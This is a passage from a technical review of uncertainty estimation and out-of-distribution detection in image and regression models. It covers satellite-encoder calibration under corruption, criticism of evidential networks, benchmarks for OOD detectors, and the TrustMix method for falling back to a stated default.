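Adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data for fitting $T$ improved single models with temperature scaling. This method can change only $T$, so the textures probably made $T$ larger, which lowered confidence on all images. This would also explain why calibration on familiar images sometimes got worse. Adding textures isn't a general remedy, because it often made ensembles worse.

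*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a new training method and reports that it has lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of corruption on two photograph datasets. These corruptions are also artificial, however, and Roschewitz and colleagues found that methods designed for calibration under shift did not necessarily beat simpler ones on realistic data.

### Satellite models under cloud, noise and blur

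Lehmann and colleagues tested a different and very common arrangement, in which the encoder that turns an image into an embedding is frozen and only a small head on top is trained for the task. Of their 16 encoders, eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline made of random filters. The head was a linear classifier for the four classification datasets and a small decoder network for the five segmentation datasets, where the model labels every pixel.

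On clean images, the satellite and photograph encoders were about equally accurate and well calibrated. The following table gives averages over the classification datasets at increasing levels of corruption.

| Corruption | Level | Accuracy, all encoders | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, photograph encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Cloud | 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud | 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
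| Sensor noise | 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise | 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur | 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur | 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Nearly all the models became overconfident. Wrong answers are excusable at cloud level 5, where cloud covers the whole image, but a model should not be highly confident in them.

Calibration on clean images barely predicted which encoders would be well calibrated under cloud. The rank correlation between their order on clean images and their order at cloud level 3 was only 0.07, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Swin-Tiny, a small network trained on photographs, had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) of all 16 on clean images (0.064) but the lowest at cloud level 3 (0.09).

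Segmentation showed the same tendency under noise and blur. Under the heaviest blur, ECE averaged 4.75 times its clean value for the satellite encoders and 3.47 times for the photograph encoders. Lehmann and colleagues left cloud out of this test because one dataset has labels for real clouds, and adding artificial clouds would have made those labels wrong.

#### Three attempts at a remedy

On the classification datasets, Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on 400 clean images, as an engineer with no cloudy images would have to. At cloud level 3, the scaling left the satellite encoders' average ECE at 0.40 and raised the photograph encoders' average from 0.24 to 0.25. Swin-Tiny's ECE rose by 0.07. Swin-Tiny was probably underconfident on clean images, which would have made the fitted $T$ less than 1 and raised the model's confidence on every image.

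Ensembles of five linear heads did not improve calibration consistently. At cloud level 5, they lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.18 for one encoder, OLMo-Base, but raised it by 0.03 for another, Prithvi. Most of the miscalibration remained. Some of the improvement may come from optimisation rather than averaging, because the ensemble's heads and the single heads were trained with different optimisation methods.

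A Gaussian-process head had roughly half the expected calibration error (ECE) of a linear head under severe cloud, at similar accuracy. On clean images, which a satellite operator might meet most often, its ECE was about 0.108, three times the linear head's 0.036. A model that is less confident about everything would produce the same pattern. Showing that the head responds to cloud would require comparing it with a linear head whose temperature $T$ had been raised until its clean ECE was also 0.108.

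The head was also not distance-aware in the sense described above. Lehmann and colleagues first tried a distance-based kernel, but the results were unstable, so they switched to a linear one. A Gaussian process with a linear kernel is equivalent to a linear classifier with uncertain weights. Its uncertainty depends on the embedding's direction and length rather than the embedding's distance from the training examples.

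#### Rigid embeddings

To find out why confidence stayed high, Lehmann and colleagues compared the embeddings of clean and corrupted versions of the same images. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that is 1 if the embeddings keep the same arrangement relative to each other. It averaged about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the photograph encoders. Corruption therefore changed the arrangement of the satellite encoders' embeddings less, although it reduced their accuracy at least as much.

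Confidence was also more weakly correlated with how far an image's embedding had moved for satellite encoders (−0.07) than for photograph encoders (−0.17). About 14% of the satellite encoders' predictions were wrong, had a confidence above 0.9 and came from embeddings that had moved more than the median distance, compared with 6% for the photograph encoders.

This suggests that corruption may remove the information needed to recognise a forest while hardly changing the embedding. The head's confidence would then barely fall, and its predictions would hardly move towards the cautious default that Kang and colleagues observed.

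The evidence is only correlational. More rigid encoders tended to have a larger rise in ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, but the correlation was statistically significant in only six. One encoder, Panopticon, was rigid yet made the fewest confident mistakes of this kind. The two groups of encoders also differed in design, size and training method. Photograph encoders often train on blurred or recoloured images, which may have prepared them for some of these corruptions.

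#### Declining the least confident answers

Lehmann and colleagues then tested whether confidence could at least pick out the images a person should check. They removed the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence and measured accuracy on the rest. The improvement shrank to zero as severity rose, and accuracy fell for a few encoders.

This test becomes very hard to pass at high severity. When only 15% of answers are right, even a perfect signal that removed only mistakes would raise accuracy to 16.7%. The other measure is more informative. It averages the difference between the signal's error rate and that of an ideal signal, which always removes mistakes first, over every possible share of declined images. The average is zero for the ideal signal and $-a \ln a$ for a signal with no information, where $a$ is the model's accuracy.

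| Condition | Accuracy | Measured excess error | Excess error with no information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.26 |
| Cloud level 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.367 | 0.51 |
| Cloud level 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.285 | 0.71 |

The ratios are rough because they use accuracies averaged over encoders and datasets, and the true ones are probably somewhat higher. They suggest that confidence lost much, but not quite all, of its value as a signal under cloud. An operator who declined the least confident 10% of answers at cloud level 5 would still receive mostly wrong answers, many of them confident.

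#### Limits of the frozen-encoder test

These results are limited evidence about ensembles in general. Every member of the ensemble received the same embedding, so none could use information that the encoder had discarded. The members were also likely to be similar, because a linear classifier trained with the usual loss and a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, which training approaches from any starting point. Members of a deep ensemble vary more because whole networks have many different solutions.

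That may explain much of the difference from the more encouraging results for ensembles of whole networks. Ovadia and colleagues had found that methods confined to the last layer did badly, and all three remedies that Lehmann and colleagues tried act at or after the last layer. The foundation models that Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned for each task were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. The shifts also differed, so we can't conclude that fine-tuning would fix the satellite models.

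Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge that full fine-tuning is untested in their setting. They cite work in which the choice of fine-tuning method hardly changed the accuracy of satellite models under real shifts, but that work did not measure calibration. They also defend frozen encoders with small heads as the usual way to deploy these models. Their results are directly relevant to an operator who downloads an encoder and trains only a head, except that the corruptions were artificial.

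### Do Dirichlet-based networks measure epistemic uncertainty?

Neither Ovadia and colleagues nor Lehmann and colleagues tested Dirichlet-based networks. Supporters say these networks perform excellently on tasks such as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, but critics argue that they do not measure epistemic uncertainty at all, however well they perform.

The central criticism is mathematical. Let $Q$ be the network's distribution over sets of class probabilities $\pi$. A typical evidential loss, before any extra penalty, is an average over $Q$:

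$$L(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim Q}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\ell(\pi, y)\,\bigr]$$

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) calls this approach second-order risk minimisation. An average can never be lower than the smallest value in it, so the loss is lowest when $Q$ puts all its weight on the best $\pi$. Suppose 70% of the training images with a certain appearance show forest and 30% show pasture. The optimal $Q$ is then a spike at those probabilities, whether there were ten such images or ten million, and a spike implies no epistemic uncertainty.

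The extra penalty prevents the collapse by pulling $Q$ towards a flat distribution, but then the designers' choice of penalty determines how far $Q$ spreads. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, derive a loss with a penalty of weight $\lambda$. If the network can fit that loss perfectly, it follows that

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{p_k}{\lambda}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{K + 1/\lambda}$$

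where $p_k$ is the true share of class $k$. The number of training images doesn't appear. With three classes, $u$ is 0.75 if $\lambda$ is 1 and about 0.03 if $\lambda$ is 0.01. Designers do use very different weights. *probly* uses 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet, though with a loss based on squared error, for which this exact formula doesn't hold.

Another objection, made in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), is that the uncertainty of real deep networks rarely has the shape of a Dirichlet distribution. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) says that evidential methods rely on heuristic interpretations of epistemic uncertainty, and proposes a different mathematical basis. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, conclude that when evidential networks do well in practice, they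 do so despite quantifying uncertainty poorly. Adding uncertainty about the model's parameters can help, but it requires more computation, which removes part of the reason for using a single network.

Liu and colleagues defend evidential networks, though they agree that $u$ does not reflect uncertainty about parameters, because the network has only one setting of them. They say $u$ measures "distributional uncertainty", which is how widely the class probabilities for a given input could vary once the parameters are fixed. In their Bayesian interpretation, the evidence acts like a count of relevant examples added to a prior. They also show that when $S$ is large, the disagreement within the Dirichlet distribution, which is the same quantity as the disagreement within an ensemble, is approximately $(K-1)/(2S)$ and therefore proportional to $u$. This interpretation would explain why $u$ does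 not reach zero even with unlimited data.

"Distributional uncertainty" could be closer than parameter uncertainty to Dymond's broad definition of epistemic uncertainty, and so to what graceful degradation needs. But the new name doesn't make the network produce little evidence for an unfamiliar image. In the formula above, the total evidence is always $1/\lambda$, so it isn't a count of anything. This objection only partly applies to posterior networks, because a probability density must total 1 over the whole space of embeddings and so can't be high everywhere.

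*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on search results, offers a more modest defence. It accepts the proofs and treats the method as a useful heuristic. Rewarding spread-out distributions and stopping training early can keep $Q$ from collapsing, and the result may be a reasonable stand-in for uncertainty. That might be enough for an engineer who only wants to know which images to send to an analyst. But success on one kind of shift gives little reason to expect success on another, because the theory no longer supports that extrapolation.

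### The first two premises

The argument that a good uncertainty signal is enough for graceful failure relies on the signal being higher where the model errs, and on this remaining true as inputs drift. A rise in expected calibration error (ECE) refutes neither premise, because a badly calibrated model can still give its mistakes the lowest confidence.

The first premise is well supported on familiar data. Even the plain softmax confidence of the satellite models had only about a quarter of the excess error of an uninformative signal.

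The second premise fails gradually as the shift grows. At cloud level 3, the same signal had roughly half the excess error of an uninformative one, and at level 5 roughly seven-tenths. Ensembles of whole networks are the best-supported way to slow this decline. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, the ensembles' high-confidence answers stayed more accurate than those of most other methods on blurred photographs. But the ensembles' uncertainty estimates also got worse as the shift increased, and nobody in these studies tried them on heavily clouded satellite images.

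An operator also can't tell from confidence alone how far the decline has gone, because overconfident models are about as confident in heavy cloud as in light cloud. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for shift in the embeddings instead. Even the rigid encoders' embeddings changed as corruption increased, with average CKA falling from 0.93 at level 1 to 0.71 at level 5, so embeddings might give a detector information that confidence does not.

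## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and falling back to a stated default

Even if a system can use embeddings to detect heavy cloud that confidence scores don't reflect, it still has to decide what to output for the unusual image. Ziomek and colleagues therefore separate the question of when a system should stop trusting its model from the question of what it should predict instead. Most research on out-of-distribution detection addresses the first question and leaves the second to whoever runs the system.

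### Four OOD scores

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is a number that should be larger the less an input resembles the training data. The simplest is one minus the classifier's confidence, $1 - \max_k p_k$, where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$. It takes almost no extra computation, but it is unreliable under distribution shift in all the ways that confidence is.

The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax throws away:

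$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 have an energy of −4.07, and adding 10 to each lowers it to −14.07. Energy can help detect unfamiliar images if familiar ones produce higher logits overall, and therefore lower energy. This pattern would fit the shrinking features that Kang and colleagues observed. The method fails along the rays that Hein and colleagues studied if the largest logit keeps growing, because the energy then keeps falling and the image seems increasingly familiar.

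Other scores use the embedding $\phi(x)$, usually taken from the layer just before the logits. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the embedding is from the nearest class average $\mu_c$, relative to how much the training embeddings vary in that direction:

$$D(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes that variation. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, with a variance of 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second. An image that differs from the forest average by 2 in the first number has a distance of 2²/4 = 1. If it differs by 2 in the second number, the distance is 2²/0.25 = 16, because forest images almost never vary that much in the second number.

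Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from $\phi(x)$ to the $k$-th closest training embedding. It requires no assumption about the shape of a class. If summer and winter forests form two separate clumps, the forest average lies in the empty gap between them. An image embedded near that average has a Mahalanobis distance near zero but is far from every training example. However, the system must store and search the training embeddings.

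### Training with outliers

All four scores work with a finished classifier. Outlier exposure changes the classifier itself, by adding a second dataset of images that belong to none of its classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write the training loss as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\, \ell(f(x), y) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{out}}\, \ell(f(x'), u)$$

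where $u$ gives every class the same probability and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. The classifier minimises the second term by spreading its probability evenly over the classes whenever it sees an outlier. Hein and colleagues' training on noise images, which also lowered confidence on house numbers, was a method of this kind.

Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier normally and another with outlier exposure. The outliers improved detection on most test sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. They also made the classifier worse at classifying images with covariate shift, where its accuracy was over 10% lower than that of the ordinary classifier. For a satellite operator, this could mean flagging more lakes as unfamiliar but mislabelling more hazy forests.

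An alternative is to give the classifier an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognised that bottles and cans were neither, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Measuring a detector

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen familiar one. If three familiar images score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5, the detector correctly orders five of the six pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, so its AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

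AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working system needs one. Researchers often choose the threshold at which the system accepts 95% of familiar images, then report the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. This is the false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR@95, and lower is better. "Positive" here means familiar, but in computer security it means an attack, so FPR@95 there is the share of harmless traffic flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks.

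Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 satellite images show lakes, which are unfamiliar to the model. A detector with an FPR@95 of 17% catches 83 of them and misses 17. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900 images, which is 495. Only about one flagged image in seven shows a lake, so the work of handling false alarms may matter more to the operator than a few points of AUROC.

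### Results on current benchmarks

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an enlarged version of OpenOOD, compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. Results on its near and far datasets can differ greatly. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports these results for a detector built on a model that connects images with text:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, similar photographs (near) | 37.3% | 0.918 |
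| CIFAR-10 | MNIST, handwritten digits (far) | 0.0% | 1.000 |
| ImageNet | NINCO, classes missing from ImageNet (near) | 60.9% | 0.842 |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 18.2% | 0.967 |

A stronger network can do much better on NINCO. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on several large classifiers. The best pairing of detector and classifier had an FPR@95 of 16.9% on NINCO.

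Rozumnyi and colleagues suspected that such benchmark results overstate how well detectors recognize unfamiliar images. Benchmark builders usually collect the unfamiliar images separately from the familiar ones, so the two sets may differ in style as well as content, and a detector can tell them apart by style. To avoid this, the researchers looked for unfamiliar images within ImageNet. An earlier project had rechecked all 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any ImageNet class. The researchers' annotators examined these again and found 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

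On these 655 images, the classifier that reached 16.9% on NINCO had an FPR@95 of 65.0%. The best result from any ordinary classifier was 64.4%, and no combination of model and detector got below 51%. These figures measure failure on the hardest kind of novelty, where the detector can't rely on a change of style, so they aren't a fair estimate of how often detectors fail in general. Every image in the set had already fooled the people who labelled ImageNet, and over half show a close relative of the class they were mistaken for.

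### A new look or a new class?

A satellite operator wants a detector to flag the lake and accept the lightly clouded forest, provided the classifier can still label the forest. A detector that responds mainly to appearance does the reverse. *OpenOOD v1.5* includes a "full-spectrum" test that considers generalisation to shifted images together with detection of new classes.

Detectors can also learn to recognise particular test sets. Some are fitted using OOD examples, and researchers normally check them on other images from the same OOD dataset. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) held out the entire dataset instead. The next table gives average AUROC, multiplied by 100, under both checks.

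| What the detector uses | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed formula, no OOD data | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| 13 summary numbers, linear fit | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| The whole embedding, linear fit | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the detector that looked best under the usual check did worse on a new dataset than a fixed formula that was not fitted to any out-of-distribution data. The formula compares an embedding's distance from the nearest class with how much its distances from all the classes vary.

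Lee and Kang traced most of the problem to detectors being able to tell which classes an image resembled. They gave one detector a list of an image's distances from every class, and another the same list sorted by size. The unsorted list allows a rule such as "images near class 412 are unfamiliar", which works only for one collection of images. Sorting prevents such rules, and with it the gap between the two checks shrank on every network they tested.

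The common practice of choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation dataset did not inflate results. Most detectors have few such constants, so Lee and Kang's finding doesn't discredit the whole literature, but it is a reason to distrust large gains from detectors with many fitted parameters. A different kind of image may also require new constants. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) repeats the search for settings on each benchmark, because researchers developed and tuned most detectors on ordinary photographs.

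In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) trained a small neural network to detect attacks on computer networks, leaving one family of attacks out of the training data at a time. On one benchmark, the model flagged the missing family in all nine trials. On another, its AUROC for reconnaissance attacks, in which an intruder probes a network, was below 0.5, meaning it tended to rank these attacks as less suspicious than harmless traffic. A threshold Santillana set for flagging unknown attacks on one benchmark also worked poorly on another.

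### What can a detector learn from familiar data?

In 2022 Fang and several co-authors proved that no algorithm can learn out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in certain general settings. Fang, Li and Liu develop the theory further in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Roughly, they call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets close to the lowest possible error for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

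Suppose each satellite image has an embedding between 0 and 1, and rivers fall between 0.8 and 1. In one region, lakes fall in the same interval and outnumber rivers, so the best detector rejects everything in that interval. Another region has no lakes, so the best detector accepts everything in that interval. The training images are identical in both cases. An algorithm given only those images must produce the same detector for both regions, so it will do badly in at least one.

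Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they give theoretical support for some existing methods. In the example, the problem is that lakes and rivers overlap, so an embedding that separated them would solve it.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that earlier negative results use too strict a standard of success. That standard, uniform learnability, requires one amount of data to be enough in every case. Several of the results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that lets the amount vary from case to case. This is of limited practical help, because an operator doesn't know which case applies and so can't tell whether the training set is large enough.

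### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues make the broader objection that distance scores and logit-based scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A distance score measures whether an embedding is far from the training embeddings, and a logit-based score measures whether the classifier is unsure which familiar label to choose. They argue that no adjustment to the scores can fix this, because a classifier has no reason to learn features that only unfamiliar inputs would reveal.

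In one simple experiment, a network could tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. Its training had not required it to represent the difference between cats and dogs, so its embeddings of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

To see how much of the error comes from such overlap in larger models, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar images, using correct labels, which real detectors never have. The classifier still could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes. With the largest model they tested, over 5% of the error remained. They treat this as the minimum error for every method based on embeddings. That claim is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear detector, or one that reads earlier layers,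 might find differences that this classifier missed.

Some of the error also comes from irrelevant directions in the embedding. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for detecting a given out-of-distribution dataset, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs the model will receive.

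Scores based on logits can make familiar inputs look unfamiliar and unfamiliar inputs look familiar. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier rightly has low confidence in any single label. The scores separated these familiar images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures produced as much confidence as familiar images did, and detection was no better than chance.

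#### Ensembles, Bayesian methods and density models

Li and colleagues also reject epistemic uncertainty as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Unlimited familiar data would remove uncertainty about a model's parameters, but the model could still encounter things outside that data, such as lakes. In a small Bayesian classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, they found that detection got worse as they added training data.

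The best detector of unfamiliar inputs depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, where $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ is the probability density of unfamiliar inputs and $p(x)$ is the density under the training distribution. A model of the training inputs estimates only $p(x)$, which doesn't determine the ratio, so a more accurate model can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues give an example with one number per input. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, and both have a variance of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags numbers far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, flags only high numbers and gets about 0.92, because the unfamiliar inputs tend to be higher than the familiar ones.

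#### Replies

The argument shows that OOD scores carry no guarantee, but they can still be useful, since an FPR@95 of 16.9% on NINCO is far better than chance. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes before specialising generally improves detection, although they don't think size alone will solve the problem.

What a detector should flag depends on its purpose. To fail gracefully, a system needs to detect when its model's answers are unreliable, which is different from detecting whether an input came from the training distribution. For example, flagging a familiar kind of photograph may be useful if it contains both a dog and a ball and the classifier can't choose between them. An image of a lightly clouded forest comes from a different distribution, but flagging it wastes an analyst's time if the classifier labels it correctly.

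For example, Li and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then counted SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, as out-of-distribution. Detectors based on uncertainty scores accepted over 95% of the SNLI pairs at the usual threshold. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so accepting a pair is a mistake only if the model then labels it incorrectly.

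Even if this reply is right, the detector that accepted dogs as cats still fails, because each dog the classifier accepts is both an undetected out-of-distribution input and a confident mistake. Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether the aim is to generalise to shifted inputs or to detect them. They also recommend developing methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

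### Mixing a model with a fallback

Even a perfect detector gives only a number. TrustMix, the method that Ziomek and colleagues propose, uses that number to blend the model's prediction with a fallback chosen in advance. If $p_f$ is the model's predictive distribution and $p_0$ is the fallback, the output is

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathcal{T}(x)\, p_f(y \mid x) + (1 - \mathcal{T}(x))\, p_0(y \mid x)$$

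The trust $\mathcal{T}(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. A gate calculates it from an OOD score $D(x)$, normally a Mahalanobis distance averaged over several layers and measured from the centre of all the training embeddings:

$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{g(D(x))}}$$

Here $g$ is a very small neural network whose weights are all positive and whose activation functions never decrease. As the score $D$ rises, $g$ therefore never falls, so trust never rises. Trust also approaches zero as $D$ grows without limit. Both properties hold for any positive weights, so they don't depend on training going well.

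For a model that predicts a number, let $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f^2$ be the mean and variance of its prediction, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ those of the fallback. The mixture has

$$\mu = \mathcal{T}\mu_f + (1-\mathcal{T})\mu_0$$

$$\sigma^2 = \mathcal{T}\sigma_f^2 + (1-\mathcal{T})\sigma_0^2 + \mathcal{T}(1-\mathcal{T})(\mu_f - \mu_0)^2$$

Suppose the model predicts a mean of 10 with a variance of 1, the fallback has a mean of 2 and a variance of 9, and trust is 0.25. The mixture's mean is 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, and its variance is 0.25 + 6.75 + 12 = 19. The 12, which is most of the variance, comes from the disagreement between the model and the fallback. TrustMix then replaces the mixture with a single bell curve that has the same mean and variance.

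| Trust | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 19 |
| 0 | 2 | 9 |

The variance rises and then falls again as trust disappears. An alarm that triggers at a variance of 15 would therefore detect moderately unfamiliar inputs but miss the most unfamiliar ones. An operator who wants to see the decline in trust should monitor the trust value as well as the variance.

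#### Fitting the gate without unfamiliar data

Engineers fit the gate on held-out validation data from the training distribution. They choose the gate's parameters and a correction to the scale of the model's own predictions to minimise the negative log-likelihood. This is the average of $-\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$, which is high when the predicted probabilities of the true answers are low.

This can work because some familiar inputs are more unusual than others. If the model does worse on the unusual ones, the gate can lower the loss by relying less on the model as $D$ rises. Ziomek and colleagues tested this explanation on two tasks by deleting validation examples. Deleting those with the highest scores usually harmed performance on shifted data much more than deleting the same number at random.

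The gate still has to extrapolate. If validation scores run from 1 to 12 and a cloudy image scores 40, the design guarantees only that trust at 40 is no higher than at 12. How quickly trust falls between those scores depends on how a small network behaves outside its training data. TrustMix extrapolates over one number instead of all possible images, which makes the extrapolation easier to plot and inspect.

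#### Choosing the fallback

An engineer who knows something about unfamiliar conditions can build that knowledge into $p_0$. For example, a system that forecasts river levels might revert to the seasonal average. If the engineer has no such knowledge, TrustMix uses a bell curve with the mean and variance of the model's predictions on the training data. This resembles the optimal constant solution that ordinary networks sometimes drift towards, but here the engineers choose it explicitly.

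The default may be somewhat too narrow, because it uses the variance of the model's predictions and the real answers also vary around those predictions. For example, if temperatures have a variance of 25 and the model's predictions account for 16 of it, the default will have a variance of 16 rather than 25.

For classifiers, TrustMix blends logits instead of probabilities, giving less weight to logits that are more uncertain. Ziomek and colleagues also tried blending the probabilities with a uniform distribution over the classes. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, this raised a vision transformer's expected calibration error from 0.021 to 0.104. Both methods assign probability only to the classes the model was trained on.

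### How well TrustMix performed

The next table gives the median negative log-likelihood on shifted data for models that predict numbers. Lower values are better, and they can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

| Task | Uncorrected model | Best alternative | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions, constant scale | 18.99 | 2.18 | 1.44 |
| Synthetic functions, shrinking scale | 11.29 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
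| Weather at new stations and times | 1.64 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Power of a ship's engine | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Corrupted photographs of faces | 8.36 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Review scores, Google Play | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Review scores, TripAdvisor | 1.57 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Review scores, Yelp | 1.72 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

The synthetic functions had ten inputs, each ranging from −1 to 1 in training and from −2 to 2 in testing, so only about one test point in 1,000 lay inside the training region. TrustMix came close to the best achievable scores of 1.39 and 0.64. However, these functions came from Gaussian processes, which return to a fixed average far from the data, much as the fallback assumes. The same fallback would have been badly wrong for a function that kept increasing.

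The gains are smaller on the real tasks, which are a better guide. On faces, most of the improvement came from using distance in any form. A simple alternative that multiplies the model's stated spread by $A + B\,D(x)$, where $A$ and $B$ are fitted constants, cut the loss from 8.36 to 2.12. TrustMix's intervals for weather and engine power also contained the true value slightly less often than those of other methods, although Ziomek and colleagues had not fitted any of the methods for that purpose.

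TrustMix then guided a search for the highest point of an unknown function, which requires predictions far from any point already tried. In rankings averaged over seven functions, it nearly matched a full Gaussian process with two inputs, and it ranked above an approximate one with ten inputs and 5,000 starting points, where a full Gaussian process is too slow.

#### Comparison with density-aware calibration

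Density-aware calibration (DAC) is an earlier method that varies its correction with the input. According to Ziomek and colleagues, it estimates how densely training examples surround an image's internal representation and raises the temperature where the density is low. The probabilities become $\mathrm{softmax}(z/T(x))$, where $z$ is the vector of logits and $T(x)$ is the temperature for image $x$. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, raising $T$ from 1 to 10 lowers the top probability from 0.94 to 0.41. As $T$ keeps rising, all the classes approach equal probability, so DAC implicitly falls back to equal probabilities, and engineers cannot choose a different default.

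Ziomek and colleagues compared the methods on clean photographs and on photographs with the most severe level of corruption. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) for one network on each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.063 | 0.288 | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.225 | 0.034 | 0.101 |
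| DAC | 0.039 | 0.273 | 0.037 | 0.074 |
| TrustMix | 0.033 | 0.192 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

TrustMix had a lower ECE than DAC in every column. On corrupted images, though, its lead over temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 and over no correction on ImageNet was within the margin of error. DAC had a slightly better negative log-likelihood on corrupted ImageNet images (3.24 against 3.28), and the two were about equal on CIFAR-100. These averages cover only three runs. TrustMix's developers ran the comparison, although they gave TrustMix and DAC the same internal layers. All the shifted images came from familiar classes, so the test did not cover semantic shift.

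### Does distance track error?

TrustMix helps only if the model does worse on inputs with higher scores, $D(x)$. Ziomek and colleagues measured the rank correlation between $D(x)$ and the model's loss on individual inputs. It was between 0.32 and 0.40 for the three photograph datasets and 0.49 for faces, but only 0.22 for weather, 0.09 for Yelp reviews and 0.08 for engine power. All of these correlations were statistically significant, but one of 0.08 means the score gives a gate very little information about the model's loss.

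The choice of score matters for some networks. When Ziomek and colleagues replaced Mahalanobis distance with an energy score, expected calibration error on corrupted ImageNet photographs rose from 0.069 to 0.103 for a convolutional network but hardly changed for a vision transformer (0.021 to 0.023).

The distance between new and familiar data may predict a model's loss of accuracy better for whole datasets than for single inputs. *TabMF* (2026) compares the embeddings of entire tables and finds a rank correlation of 0.933 between this distance and the average loss of accuracy, though across only nine tasks. An operator could use such a measure to learn that a new region is difficult for the model, but not which images the model has got wrong.

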